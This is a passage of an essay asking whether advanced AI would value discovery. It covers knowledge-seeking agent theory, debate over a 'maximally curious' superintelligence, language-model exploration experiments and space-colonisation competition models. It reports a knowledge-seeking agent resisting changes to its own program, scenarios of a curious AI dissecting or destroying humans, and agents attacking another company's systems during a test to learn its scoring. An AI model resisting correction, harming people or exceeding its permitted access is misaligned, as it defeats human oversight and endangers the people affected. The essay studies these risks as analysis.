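If four worlds are equally likely, the agent is missing 2 bits of information, since two yes-or-no answers would identify the right one. An observation that rules out two of the worlds gives it 1 bit. The toss of a fair coin gives it no information about which world is the right one, because the result is equally likely in all four. Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it could presumably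 learn little more.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, simulated simple versions of these agents in a small maze. When the maze contained a source of noise, the agents designed to seek unpredictable observations fixated on it and didn't explore, but the agent designed to seek information explored normally. In another run, that agent still had an incentive to explore at step 200, long after it had visited every square it could reach, because it wasn't yet completely sure which squares contained a dispenser that pays out rewards. This is lasting curiosity of a sort, but the agent was going back over squares it had already visited to become slightly surer of what was on them.

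In theory, an agent can also run out of things to learn. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves this about a related agent, Inq, whose chance of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn. If its initial uncertainty is finite, it can learn only a finite amount, and its chance of exploring falls towards zero. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely worlds can't expect to gain more than 10 bits, however long it lives. Even an infinite list of worlds may hold little to learn. If the first has a probability of a half, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, the agent can't expect to gain more than 2 bits.

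An agent that wanted only knowledge would have the same limited amount to learn if it began with the same uncertainty, but it might react differently. Inq also seeks rewards, so exploring becomes less attractive to it as there is less left to learn. The knowledge-seeking agent has no other goal, so it would pursue even a billionth of a bit of information if that was all it could get. Neither agent is much like a real machine, which couldn't hold every possible world in its memory and might go on learning and forgetting like the courier robot.

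Thorough curiosity is also dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) considered agents that explore enough to guarantee that they eventually act optimally in any computable world. They proved that, under one assumption about the real world, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. It has to keep trying things to be sure it hasn't missed a better option, and sooner or later it tries something that ruins it. Cohen and Hutter propose an agent that explores safely with a mentor's help but is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor. If they are right, machines that survive for billions of years will leave some things unexplored.

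Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. Of the four agents they compared, it was the only one that did what its designers had asked. This doesn't establish whether people would be safe with it, since nothing in its goal concerns people.

### Whether interesting humans would be safe

When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said the best safety plan he could think of was to make an AI "maximally curious". He thought an AI that was trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He compared Earth with Mars, which is much duller. He preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

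Schmidhuber is more cautious. He expects AIs to be fascinated with life and with their own origins, which would give them a reason to preserve humanity, but he thinks their fascination with life will end once they understand it. If their curiosity is what protects humans, that protection would end then too, which might take a superintelligence a month or a million years.

There is some reason to hope that a curious AI would protect humans. People protect the Galápagos Islands partly because biologists find them fascinating, and biologists often prefer to watch animals without disturbing them. Life on Earth took four billion years to evolve, and nobody could repeat the process exactly, so a machine that didn't know what it might want to study later would have some reason not to destroy it. Machines that had spread into space would also give up little energy by leaving the Earth alone, since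 the biosphere receives so little of the Sun's light.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to Musk that month by pointing out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, which rarely ends well for the flies. Being interesting may give an AI a reason to keep humans, but not to treat them well. It might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity happy and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might also decide it could learn more by keeping people in tanks and poking them.

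Even an AI that was interested in happy humans might not stay interested. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally set up colonies of extremely contented rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. He also doubts that leaving human society intact is an efficient way to study it. An AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations, which could be crude if that took fewer resources. Biologists who leave animals undisturbed can't simulate them this way. If they could copy an island perfectly into a computer, they would need a reason other than curiosity to protect the real one.

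Another problem with Musk's comparison with Mars is that a curious AI that could rearrange matter would compare humans with everything else it could make from the same atoms. Alexander suggests intelligent lizard-people, whom the AI might find more interesting after studying humans for a thousand years. He expects a maximally curious superintelligence to scan everyone, destroy the inconvenient originals, run the simulations until it got bored, and eventually turn the Earth into a very big particle accelerator. Some of this is a joke, but each step follows from wanting only to know things.

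In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in terms of resources. They say a superintelligence that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an especially efficient means of producing truths. A partial answer is that machines that had filled the galaxy would lose little by sparing the Earth, but in their early years the Earth would be most of what they had. And a machine that wanted only knowledge would have no reason to give up even a little of it to spare people who had nothing left to teach it.

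Alexander also doubts that anyone knows how to make an AI curious in the intended way. The AI in his example that passed every test of curiosity but really wanted a record of every atom might destroy the solar system so that it could be certain it knew everything about what was left. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, because children would complicate its task. An AI that measured interest by complexity might prefer random noise to humans. Researchers can design around the noise problem, as Orseau and colleagues did, but they have to notice it first.

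Alexander argues that people could tell an AI that follows orders to be as curious as possible, then tell it to stop if it starts dissecting someone, but they couldn't stop an AI made to be maximally curious from the beginning. Ring and Orseau's work gives this some theoretical support, because their knowledge-seeking agent resists changes to its own program. Such resistance would help a machine's curiosity last, but it would also make it hard for people to correct a mistake in that curiosity.

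Alexander likes the goal of understanding the universe and objects only to making it the whole of a safety plan. An AI could have that goal and also care about people. It might well leave them in peace after learning everything it wanted to know about them, but it would do so because it cared about them. Its builders would have had to decide what caring about people involves, which is the decision Musk hoped to avoid.

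## What today's AI systems show

Most of the machines discussed so far have been imaginary, or small programs in mazes and video games. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are closer to the machines that might one day run the world. Many of them now work as agents, taking an action on a computer, reading the result and choosing the next action. Researchers have tested how well they explore and whether they do it without being told to. Whether they value exploration is a separate question, because a system can be good at exploring without doing it unprompted or caring about it.

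### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In March 2026 it released a set of games that test whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar world by acting in it. In the games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of coloured squares and has at most seven controls, with no explanation of what they do or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and anything that resembled an existing game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the set only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt.

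The score depends on how many moves the player needs, including moves spent finding out how the game works:

*score for a level = (moves a good human tester needed ÷ moves the AI needed)²*

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. Later levels count more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

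The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. It could have reached that score by matching the human's efficiency on the first level of about one game in thirteen and completing nothing else. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Date | Model | Standard test | With the model's reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
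| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The last column shows how much the results depend on memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the game instead of cutting them off, the same model did about five times as well. Rentschler and Roberts's much simpler agents also stopped exploring when they had too little memory. Some of the early failures may therefore have been caused by a lack of memory rather than an inability to explore.

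ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra described the unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules, in a shorthand it made up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores come from different tests. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

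Some of the progress may be specific to this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public and had not explained the improvement. Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games called Witness, and it did worse in one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

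Even so, these results are good evidence that capable machines can investigate an unfamiliar world, though not that they enjoy it or would do it for its own sake. The foundation's paper lists setting goals from an agent's "own intrinsic drive" among the abilities to be tested, but the instructions given to every model state that its goal is to win. The human testers also had a reason to win, since they received $5 for each game they finished.

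The scoring even discourages curiosity. A player who tried an unnecessary button to find out what it did would use up moves and lose points. The ideal player, like the agent with the two levers, explores only when exploring leads to a better result.

### Discovering new elements

Before ARC-AGI-3, researchers often tested exploration with simpler tasks. In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues had models choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), Pan, Xie and Wilson thought such tasks were too narrow, because people also explore to open up new possibilities.

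Researchers had people and AI models play the video game *Little Alchemy 2*. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines elements in pairs to make new ones. There are 720 elements to find, but only about one combination in 75 works. In 500 attempts, people found 42 elements on average. Two versions of Meta's Llama model found 9 and 25, and OpenAI's GPT-4o found 35. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, found 177.

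A player might try an element because they have rarely used it, or because it is likely to lead to many others. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People considered both reasons. The weaker models mostly chose elements they had rarely used, and the second reason had almost no effect on their choices, while it influenced o1 even more than it influenced people.

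So the weaker models sought novelty, in a sense, but this didn't make them good explorers. The larger Llama model processes its input in a long series of layers. In the second layer, Pan and colleagues found a signal for how little an element had been used, but they found a signal for how much it could lead to only in the seventy-second. The early layers also predicted the model's choices best, so the model may have more or less settled on an element before the more useful signal could affect the decision.

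o1's result may partly reflect memorized recipes, since *Little Alchemy 2* is popular and players have published its recipes online. Pan and colleagues also told every model to discover new elements, so their experiment, like ARC-AGI-3, tested how well models explore when exploration is the task.

### Walking past the answer

When people notice something odd, they often explore it without being told to. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents do the same. They left the complete solution to each task where the agent would be working. In two sets of computing tasks, the solution was in a file with "solution" in its name. In a set of everyday tasks, such as managing emails and calendars, the agent could get it by using a command described as giving the complete solution.

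| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Fixing faults in software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Emails, calendars and other everyday tasks | over 90% | 6.3% at most |

In the everyday tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the description in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

Engländer and colleagues report that the agents that saw the solution and left it alone didn't mention it in their reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that they thought using it was cheating or suspected a trap. The researchers had another language model read what these agents wrote after seeing the solution, and checked 50 of its verdicts by hand. The model found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. When the researchers put the solution in the agents' instructions instead, the agents succeeded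 much more often, so they could use it when it was part of the task.

On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b opened 46% of the solutions it saw when it reasoned at length, compared with 18% when it reasoned briefly. Telling the agents to explore first also improved their results, even on ordinary tasks with no planted solution. A special tool for editing files made agents better at fixing software but less likely to look at the solution. The researchers tried three ways of training agents to notice more, and none worked.

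Curiosity would have led many people to open that file, but an incurious agent that calculated the value of information should have opened it too, because reading it took one command and might have saved all the remaining work. These agents had neither a strong urge to look into oddities nor a good substitute for one. They were not the most capable models of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### Choosing what to learn

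In those tests, the agent already had a task, and the solution was useful for it. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a game in which players decide what to learn. The game has six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients. In each of 144 rounds, the player picks a potion, guesses its recipe and finds out whether the guess was right. An unannounced test on all six recipes follows. The researchers ran each of five models 50 times and compared them with 175 people, who received nothing extra for learning the recipes.

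People usually worked through several potions and then practised them. They got 40% of their guesses right during the game and 64% in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better than people during the game but much worse in the test. Both models tended to find a recipe that worked and keep making the same potion, and they preferred potions with only two ingredients. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout.

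Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, moved between potions about as often as people did and was almost perfect in the test. However, its 50 runs were more alike than 50 people would be.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing for curiosity, because a player could succeed in every round without learning a second recipe. GPT-5 was among the most capable models of its time and mostly repeated itself, which counts against the view that a capable mind must be curious. But Molinaro and colleagues had set GPT-5 to reason as little as possible. When they asked it to think step by step, it did somewhat better in the test, though its choice of potions hardly changed.

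Gemini's behaviour is also hard to interpret. It may have explored because it tended to learn whatever it could, or it may equally have treated the list of six potions as a to-do list, as a conscientious employee might.

### Left without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models without even a game to play, running each three times for ten cycles per run. He told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. They could keep notes between cycles and message a human operator, but had no other tools.

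The agent was active in every run. In seven runs it set itself a project and carried it out, in four it designed experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature. It always took on a project when running on OpenAI's GPT-5 or o3, and always philosophised when running on Claude Opus 4.1.

In one project, o3 began with the way ants mark good routes by scent, which programmers have copied in software that searches for short paths. It proposed adding a second scent to mark routes to avoid, worked out some of the mathematics, and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, but found four faults by tracing through the steps. In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, and called the failure a "fascinating result".

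This looks much like curiosity, but Szeider's instructions encouraged it. He described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so a model that followed instructions without being interested in anything would have explored too. He also set most of the models to vary their answers very little, which may partly explain why repeated runs were so alike. An agent that can examine only its own notes and one human operator is also likely to write about itself.

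In 18 runs, no agent asked for more capabilities, which may be more informative than what the agents did. An agent that badly wanted to know whether its ant program worked would have had an obvious reason to ask for a way to run it.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that when it let pairs of Claude models talk freely, their conversations tended to turn to consciousness, and then to gratitude and spiritual themes. These are substantial topics, but a curious pair with all of human knowledge to discuss might be expected to end up on more varied ones.

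Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for what his agents did. That writing includes many stories about machines that become conscious and wonder what they are.

### Training that narrows the search

After a language model has learned from human text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums. The model gets a reward when its final answer is right. This makes it better at reasoning but may also make it try fewer approaches.

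Researchers look for this effect by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 50% whether it gets one attempt or a hundred. A second model, with a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, scores 5% with one attempt, about 40% with ten and over 99% with a hundred. The second model is less reliable but can solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

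*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on several sets of mathematics problems. The trained models did better when given only a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. One explanation is that the training mostly taught models to favour methods they could already find and to drop less promising ones, including some that would occasionally have worked.

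*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes this. A model given a hundred attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which usually still counts as a success. When the researchers also required correct reasoning, the trained models did better than the base models however many attempts they had. This is a good reply to the claim that training adds nothing, but it doesn't show that trained models try as many different approaches, because a model can reason more soundly and still try fewer.

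Engländer and colleagues found a similar trade-off with another kind of training, in which a model imitates successful examples. They trained one copy of a model only on the everyday tasks with emails and calendars, and another on a broader range of computing tasks. On the everyday tasks, the narrowly trained copy succeeded in 44% of single attempts, compared with 35% for the broadly trained copy. With ten attempts, the broadly trained copy led by 69% to 66%. The broadly trained copy was also more likely to use the planted solution, though both copies nearly always ignored it.

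Developers have tried to keep models exploring by rewarding novelty, as others did earlier with game-playing agents. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) mentions a method called CDE, which gives extra reward based on how improbable the model's answer was by its own estimate, and how much several estimates of its likely success disagree. But novelty in writing is hard to define. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that when the reward depends on unusual words, a model can raise its score by writing nonsense. This is a version of the noisy TV problem in which the model produces the noise itself.

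These methods add some support for the weak reading of the third premise, but developers use them to get more right answers. If ordinary training narrows what a model tries, and developers correct this only as far as doing so improves results, then they are not selecting for a love of discovery. It could still appear as a side effect, as it did in animals.

### Whether the models value discovery

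None of these experiments can show whether a model wants knowledge for its own sake. What a model writes about its motives is weak evidence, because its training text contains many descriptions of the joy of finding things out. Gemini could have called its failed prediction fascinating whether or not it had anything like a scientist's interest. A model's denial that it has any interests is weak evidence too, because developers can train a model to say that.

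A model's behaviour is better evidence, but most of it can be explained without curiosity. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 presses unfamiliar buttons because it has to win. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents which attacked another company's systems during a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. That information could help them score well.

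A better experiment would offer a model knowledge it couldn't use. For example, after an agent won one of the ARC-AGI-3 games with some buttons still untested, researchers could give it a hundred more moves that didn't affect its score. They could then deduct a few points for each extra move. Only an agent that valued knowledge for its own sake would give up some of its score to find out what the buttons did.

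An agent that gave something up to gain useless knowledge might only have a habit of being thorough, learned because thoroughness often earned rewards in training. Researchers would have to test whether it did this for many different kinds of useless knowledge, and whether it continued after training that didn't reward it for doing so. An agent that gave nothing up would be easier to interpret, but the result would be evidence only about that agent. The best score on the standard ARC-AGI-3 test rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months, so a motive missing from one year's models could be present in the next year's.

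## Whether spreading through space is exploring it

The fourth premise is that the machines' investigation will extend across the cosmos. The proponents mostly argue that the machines themselves will spread across it. But something can spread through a place without investigating it, as Japanese knotweed has done across large parts of Britain since Victorian gardeners planted it.

A machine civilisation might expand because it needed matter and energy, because any member that stayed at home would lose out to its rivals, or because it wanted to know what was out there. Discovery would be the purpose only in the last case. Machines that went for resources, like a geologist drilling for copper, would stop looking once they had what they came for.

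### Why the machines would leave

In his 2024 lecture, Schmidhuber called the travellers "artificial scientists", which suggests that they go to learn. But he said they would use the resources in space to build robots, AIs, infrastructure and self-replicating factories, and didn't mention a telescope or a laboratory.

His essay in Scientific American is similar. He recalls wanting, as a boy, to build an AI that would solve the problems he couldn't solve and "also colonize the universe", as if these were separate jobs. He expects most AIs to be drawn into space by opportunities for "robots and software life". These could include chances to learn, but he mentions them between a sentence about sunlight and one about factories in the asteroid belt.

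Moravec mentioned exploration more often. In a 1992 speech, excerpted in an Elon University collection of predictions, he said that "exploration and colonization of the universe awaits", and that machines had already gone farther and seen more than people. A year later, he described worker robots that would explore as part of their job, which also included engineering and extracting raw materials.

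Moravec gave Platt a fuller account of how machines would come to live in space on their own. Robots built to serve people efficiently would look for the cheapest energy and materials, and the asteroids have plenty of both, with no rules about pollution, noise or safety. A small colony of robots could use ore and sunlight to build everything it needed, including more robots, while its parent company on Earth stayed in charge. Then one of these companies would go bankrupt and leave its research division in space unsupervised. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The machines' built-in drive to compete and be efficient would make them evolve very quickly, and they would soon turn all the nearby material into more machines.

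In Moravec's account, the stranded research division had done its research for a company that sold the results, and its drive to compete survives the company's bankruptcy. He expected little fighting among such machines, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". Instead, they would try to outsmart one another and would shrink themselves to save material for better brains. Such a machine would have excellent reasons to study its neighbours, but it would have a reason to study a distant nebula only if the nebula might be useful.

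Expansion could also destroy things that an explorer would want to see. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, imagined space reorganised so that every bit of it was doing relevant computation or "storing a useful datum". An untouched asteroid holds a record of the early solar system, but it does neither until somebody reads that record. Moravec later hoped that machines would memorise whatever was interesting before they consumed it, but machines that were expanding quickly might not.

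A civilisation that loved discovery would also head for the asteroids, because it would need metal for its telescopes and energy for its computers. Almost any ambitious goal would be a reason to send machines into space, so their spread would be very weak evidence of whether they were exploring.

### Two probes

Suppose two kinds of self-copying probe leave the same region for neighbouring stars. Both fly at half the speed of light between stars 10 light years apart, so each trip takes 20 years, and both need 30 years to build copies from material they find there. One kind, the copier, launches its copies as soon as they are ready. The other kind, the student, spends 50 years studying each star and its planets before it starts building.

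*average speed = distance between stars ÷ (years studying + years building + years flying)*

The copier advances 10 light years every 50 years, and the student advances 10 light years every 100 years. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so crossing it takes 10,000 steps of 10 light years. The table also includes students that are more thorough than this one and students that are less thorough. Its figures apply only if nobody obstructs the copier or the students.

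| Years of study at each star | Years per step | Years to cross the galaxy | Distance behind when the copier finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the copier) | 50 | 500,000 | – |
| 1 | 51 | 510,000 | about 2,000 light years |
| 50 | 100 | 1 million | 50,000 light years |
| 950 | 1,000 | 10 million | 95,000 light years |

In a real race the student would do much worse than this, because the copier would reach most stars first. The copier's first copies reach the next stars in year 70, and the student's arrive in year 120. If whoever arrives first keeps a star, the student keeps the one it began with and perhaps a few that the copiers missed.

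The copier spreads faster because studying delays launching. A third probe could build its copies, launch them, and then study the star where it stayed. Its copies would leave on the same day as the copier's, so it would fill the galaxy almost as fast and leave a probe studying every star. It would be slowed only by having to carry the extra instructions and leave some equipment behind. If that slowed it by one part in a million, it would finish about a tenth of a light year behind the copier.

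In a race for empty stars, machines that study each place before launching new probes would be eliminated, while those that can put off studying would be at much less of a disadvantage. To keep up, a curious probe that arrived at a planet full of unfamiliar life would have to spend its first 30 years there building rockets.

### How the frontier selects

The economist Robin Hanson worked out a much more general version of this race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He wanted to predict what astronomers would see if aliens had colonised part of the universe. Nobody knows what aliens want, so he looked for behaviour that would dominate the frontier whatever the first colonists wanted.

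He assumed that colonists differ in their values, that each colony acts independently, and that nobody can enforce property rights in an unoccupied star. Some colonies will then spread faster than others, and their descendants will reach the next empty stars first and keep them. If those descendants behave like their ancestors, the same thing will happen at the stars beyond. After enough generations, everyone at the frontier will descend from the colonists who kept up the highest average speed.

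If the risk of losing a probe is the same for every light year it travels, then in Hanson's model the fastest colonies, at the frontier, launch probes only when their local growth has begun to slow, because waiting lets them build more. They also send their probes so far and so fast that, on average, only one probe from each colony survives to found another.

That last result is the worst one for curiosity. If two probes from each colony regularly survived, the colonists would have resources to spare, and any lineage that used them to travel a little faster would pull ahead of the rest. This would continue until nobody at the front had anything to spare. Colonies there would give up everything that didn't help them spread, and time and material for study with no practical use would be among the first things to go. Hanson's colonists needn't want speed, but those still at the front behave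 as if they valued little else.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a version for general readers, Hanson (2008) asks whether these descendants will set aside planets of primitive life to study their evolution, or build enormous brains to calculate more digits of pi. He thinks some settled ones might, but not those near the edge, who have little to spare for luxuries. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants a million years from now, but doesn't claim that this future is likely.

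One of the more doubtful assumptions is that settlement would involve many generations, which selection needs. Colonists who hop from star to star would go through that many, as in the example with 10,000 steps. *Space races* points out that settlement over long distances involves far fewer, so competition might lead to different strategies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg consider a civilisation that launches probes from one solar system directly to every galaxy it can reach, where each probe sends copies to the stars around it. A lineage would pass through only a few generations, so evolution would have little opportunity to change the values the first builders gave it.

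### Activities that do not pay

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument that doesn't depend on a frontier. People value many activities for their own sake, including art, friendship, games and scientific discovery. Bostrom accepts that the dispositions behind these activities helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but he sees no guarantee that they will continue to do so. In a world of artificial minds that can copy and redesign themselves, the most successful might do nothing except work. If nobody restrained them, they would gradually come to own nearly everything.

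How fast this happens depends on how much of its surplus a group puts into the valued activity. Suppose three groups of machines start with equal resources. The first reinvests everything it produces and doubles its resources a hundred times. The second puts a tenth of its surplus into research it never expects to use, so it doubles only ninety times in the same period and ends up with about a thousandth as much as the first. The third puts a hundredth of its surplus into such research, doubles ninety-nine times, and ends up with half as much as the first.

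Curiosity could therefore survive a lot of competition if it used very few resources, but could almost disappear if it used many. The doubling would also have to stop eventually because the reachable universe is finite. A group that still held half as much as its rival by then would have lost fairly little.

Both arguments concern curiosity valued for its own sake. The competition favours machines that investigate only when the results are useful, so Hanson and Bostrom give reason to expect a civilisation that learns what it needs to know and then stops, rather than an ignorant one.

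### Research that wins races

Research might be so useful in the competition that the winners would be great investigators. Moravec expected automated research to produce new products, better researchers, and better models of the physical and social world, so a company that neglected it would soon fall behind.

The same could be true of probes. Suppose a civilisation launches self-copying probes but keeps a laboratory at home. After 10,000 years the laboratory finds a way to build copies in 20 years instead of 30 and radios the design to the frontier, where it arrives 2,500 years later. From then on each step takes 40 years instead of 50, and the probes finish crossing the galaxy almost 100,000 years before rivals that did no research.

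Research can win a race only if rivals don't get the resulting design too. Moravec imagined companies that did hazardous research in space and sent the results home in code, which might keep a discovery private for a while. Hanson, in his 2008 chapter, instead assumes that after a million years technology has almost stopped improving and is nearly equally available to everyone, and that colonists are already very familiar with the kinds of objects they see ahead. These assumptions rule out most of the research that could win a race. They may be reasonable for the distant future, but they poorly describe the first few thousand years, when there would be a lot left to invent.

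Even Hanson's colonists need to find some things out, so they build observatories to choose their targets. Those who have fallen behind search the terrain ahead and their own technology for even an unlikely way to catch up. In the 1998 model, colonists also spend more on finding out which stars are still unclaimed as those stars become scarce. A sensible competitor might even fund some research with no obvious use, since such research can prove useful later, as the study of Yellowstone's bacteria did. But it would cut the funding when such research stopped producing useful results, and the competition would not make it curious about a subject that could never affect the race.

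### Protecting what does not pay

A civilisation could also agree not to compete in this way. Bostrom thought lasting control over evolution would require what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could support activities it valued and hold back anyone who tried to gain an advantage by abandoning them.

In space, such an agency would have to act early. Hanson accepts that a strong and stable government could keep every colonist to one standard personality, and colonisation would then go at the pace that personality preferred. While the home system is still growing fast, it can send richer and better-equipped ships after colonists who break the rules, but it loses that advantage once its growth slows. In a mailing-list discussion of his paper in March 1998, Hanson wrote that the cost of catching colonists who had slipped ahead would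 rise roughly exponentially with their lead.

Machines might be better than people at keeping to an agreement. Selection needs variation, but a probe that checked its program against several stored copies could pass on its values with hardly any errors. A correspondent suggested to Hanson that mutant probes would settle down behind the pioneers. Hanson found this plausible but said it wasn't clear how much the probes would mutate.

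Proponents of succession can't easily use this reply, because Schmidhuber expects AIs to compete and Sutton claims that nobody can impose a single view on the world. If they are right, no agency will shield curiosity from competition. If a singleton does form, it will protect whatever it happens to value, so one that wanted titanium cubes would keep its colonies from drifting into science.

### Behind the frontier

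Most of a colonised galaxy lies far behind the edge, and machines there might have time to study it. Wei Dai raised a similar idea in the 1998 discussion, asking whether the pressure for speed would apply only at each region's borders and leave the interior fairly untouched. Hanson doubted the interior would stay that way for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out.

In Hanson's model, the region behind the frontier is rather bleak. Colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they rush after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compared this to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the thick trunks, which stand for resources that take too long to exploit, such as most of the mass of the stars. He thought the most serious gap in his analysis was that it hardly considered slower waves of colonists with different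 preferences, who might live on what the first wave had left. A wave travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed would still cover about half the volume in the same time. If these later colonists were curious, they would find plenty that nobody had examined.

By 2008 Hanson was more hopeful about the interior. A lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few colonists behind permanently, and those colonists could turn the region from "dead and empty to lively and full". They would also be fairly secure, because conquering even a moderately developed star would take more resources than the conqueror would gain. Long-range weapons might still destroy a colony, but the attacker would not gain its resources. A machine in such a colony could therefore spend a million years on one planet.

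Schmidhuber expects AIs to travel by radio once there are receivers to send them to, so curious AI scientists might not have to make the first journey. Probes without curiosity could build the receivers, and the scientists could follow at the speed of light. But the probes would let them in only if the probes' builders had arranged it or if the scientists had something to offer.

Hanson thought colonists who stay put might do almost anything, because the race for the frontier selects only weakly against staying and hardly affects what they do afterwards. They might study the local planets, make titanium cubes, or calculate pi. If machines settle the galaxy this way, what they do there will depend largely on the values that they, or the machines that built them, had when they set out.

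## The charge of projection

Moravec and Schmidhuber love discovery, and they expect machines to love it too. Critics suspect them of projection, which means ascribing one's own trait to another mind without evidence about that mind.

### What the charge amounts to

Projection is a fault in how someone reached a belief. A scientist who values discovery may find it hard to imagine a great mind that doesn't, and so expect every great mind to value it. If she has no other reason, her expectation reflects her own values and is not evidence about machines.

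The belief that advanced AI will be curious may be true even if people hold it only because they project their own curiosity onto machines. A man who loves opera might buy his new neighbour a ticket to *Tosca* because he assumes that everybody loves opera, and she may happen to love it too. A critic who proves projection has removed one bad reason for expecting curious machines, but still needs evidence about machines to show that they won't be curious.

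Reasoning from oneself can be sound. Anyone who has touched a hot pan can predict that a stranger who touches one will snatch their hand away, because the stranger has the same sort of nerves. A similar inference about a machine is sound only if something would give the machine the same trait, such as a reward that somebody built in.

One way to test for projection is to ask whether a person with different tastes would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. Moravec and Schmidhuber's prediction that machines will be fascinated by their own origins does badly on this test, because someone who had never cared where life came from would probably not have thought of it. Schmidhuber's claim that a machine learns more if it can choose its own experiments does well, since an incurious engineer could reach it by studying how programs learn. The charge mostly doesn't apply to Sutton, because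 he recommends rewarding machines for understanding and doesn't predict that they will love it.

### From Moravec's first critics to Yudkowsky

The early attacks on Moravec were fierce, but they were not about projection. Joseph Weizenbaum, who compared *Mind Children* to *Mein Kampf*, had fled the Nazis as a boy. In an interview with Pörksen in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, he linked Moravec's ideas to an old belief among AI researchers that they could create something better and more perfect than a human being. He seems to have objected to their low opinion of people, regardless of what goals the machines would have.

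Weizenbaum knew about projection from his own work. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by rephrasing what people typed as questions. Some users confided in it as if it understood them.

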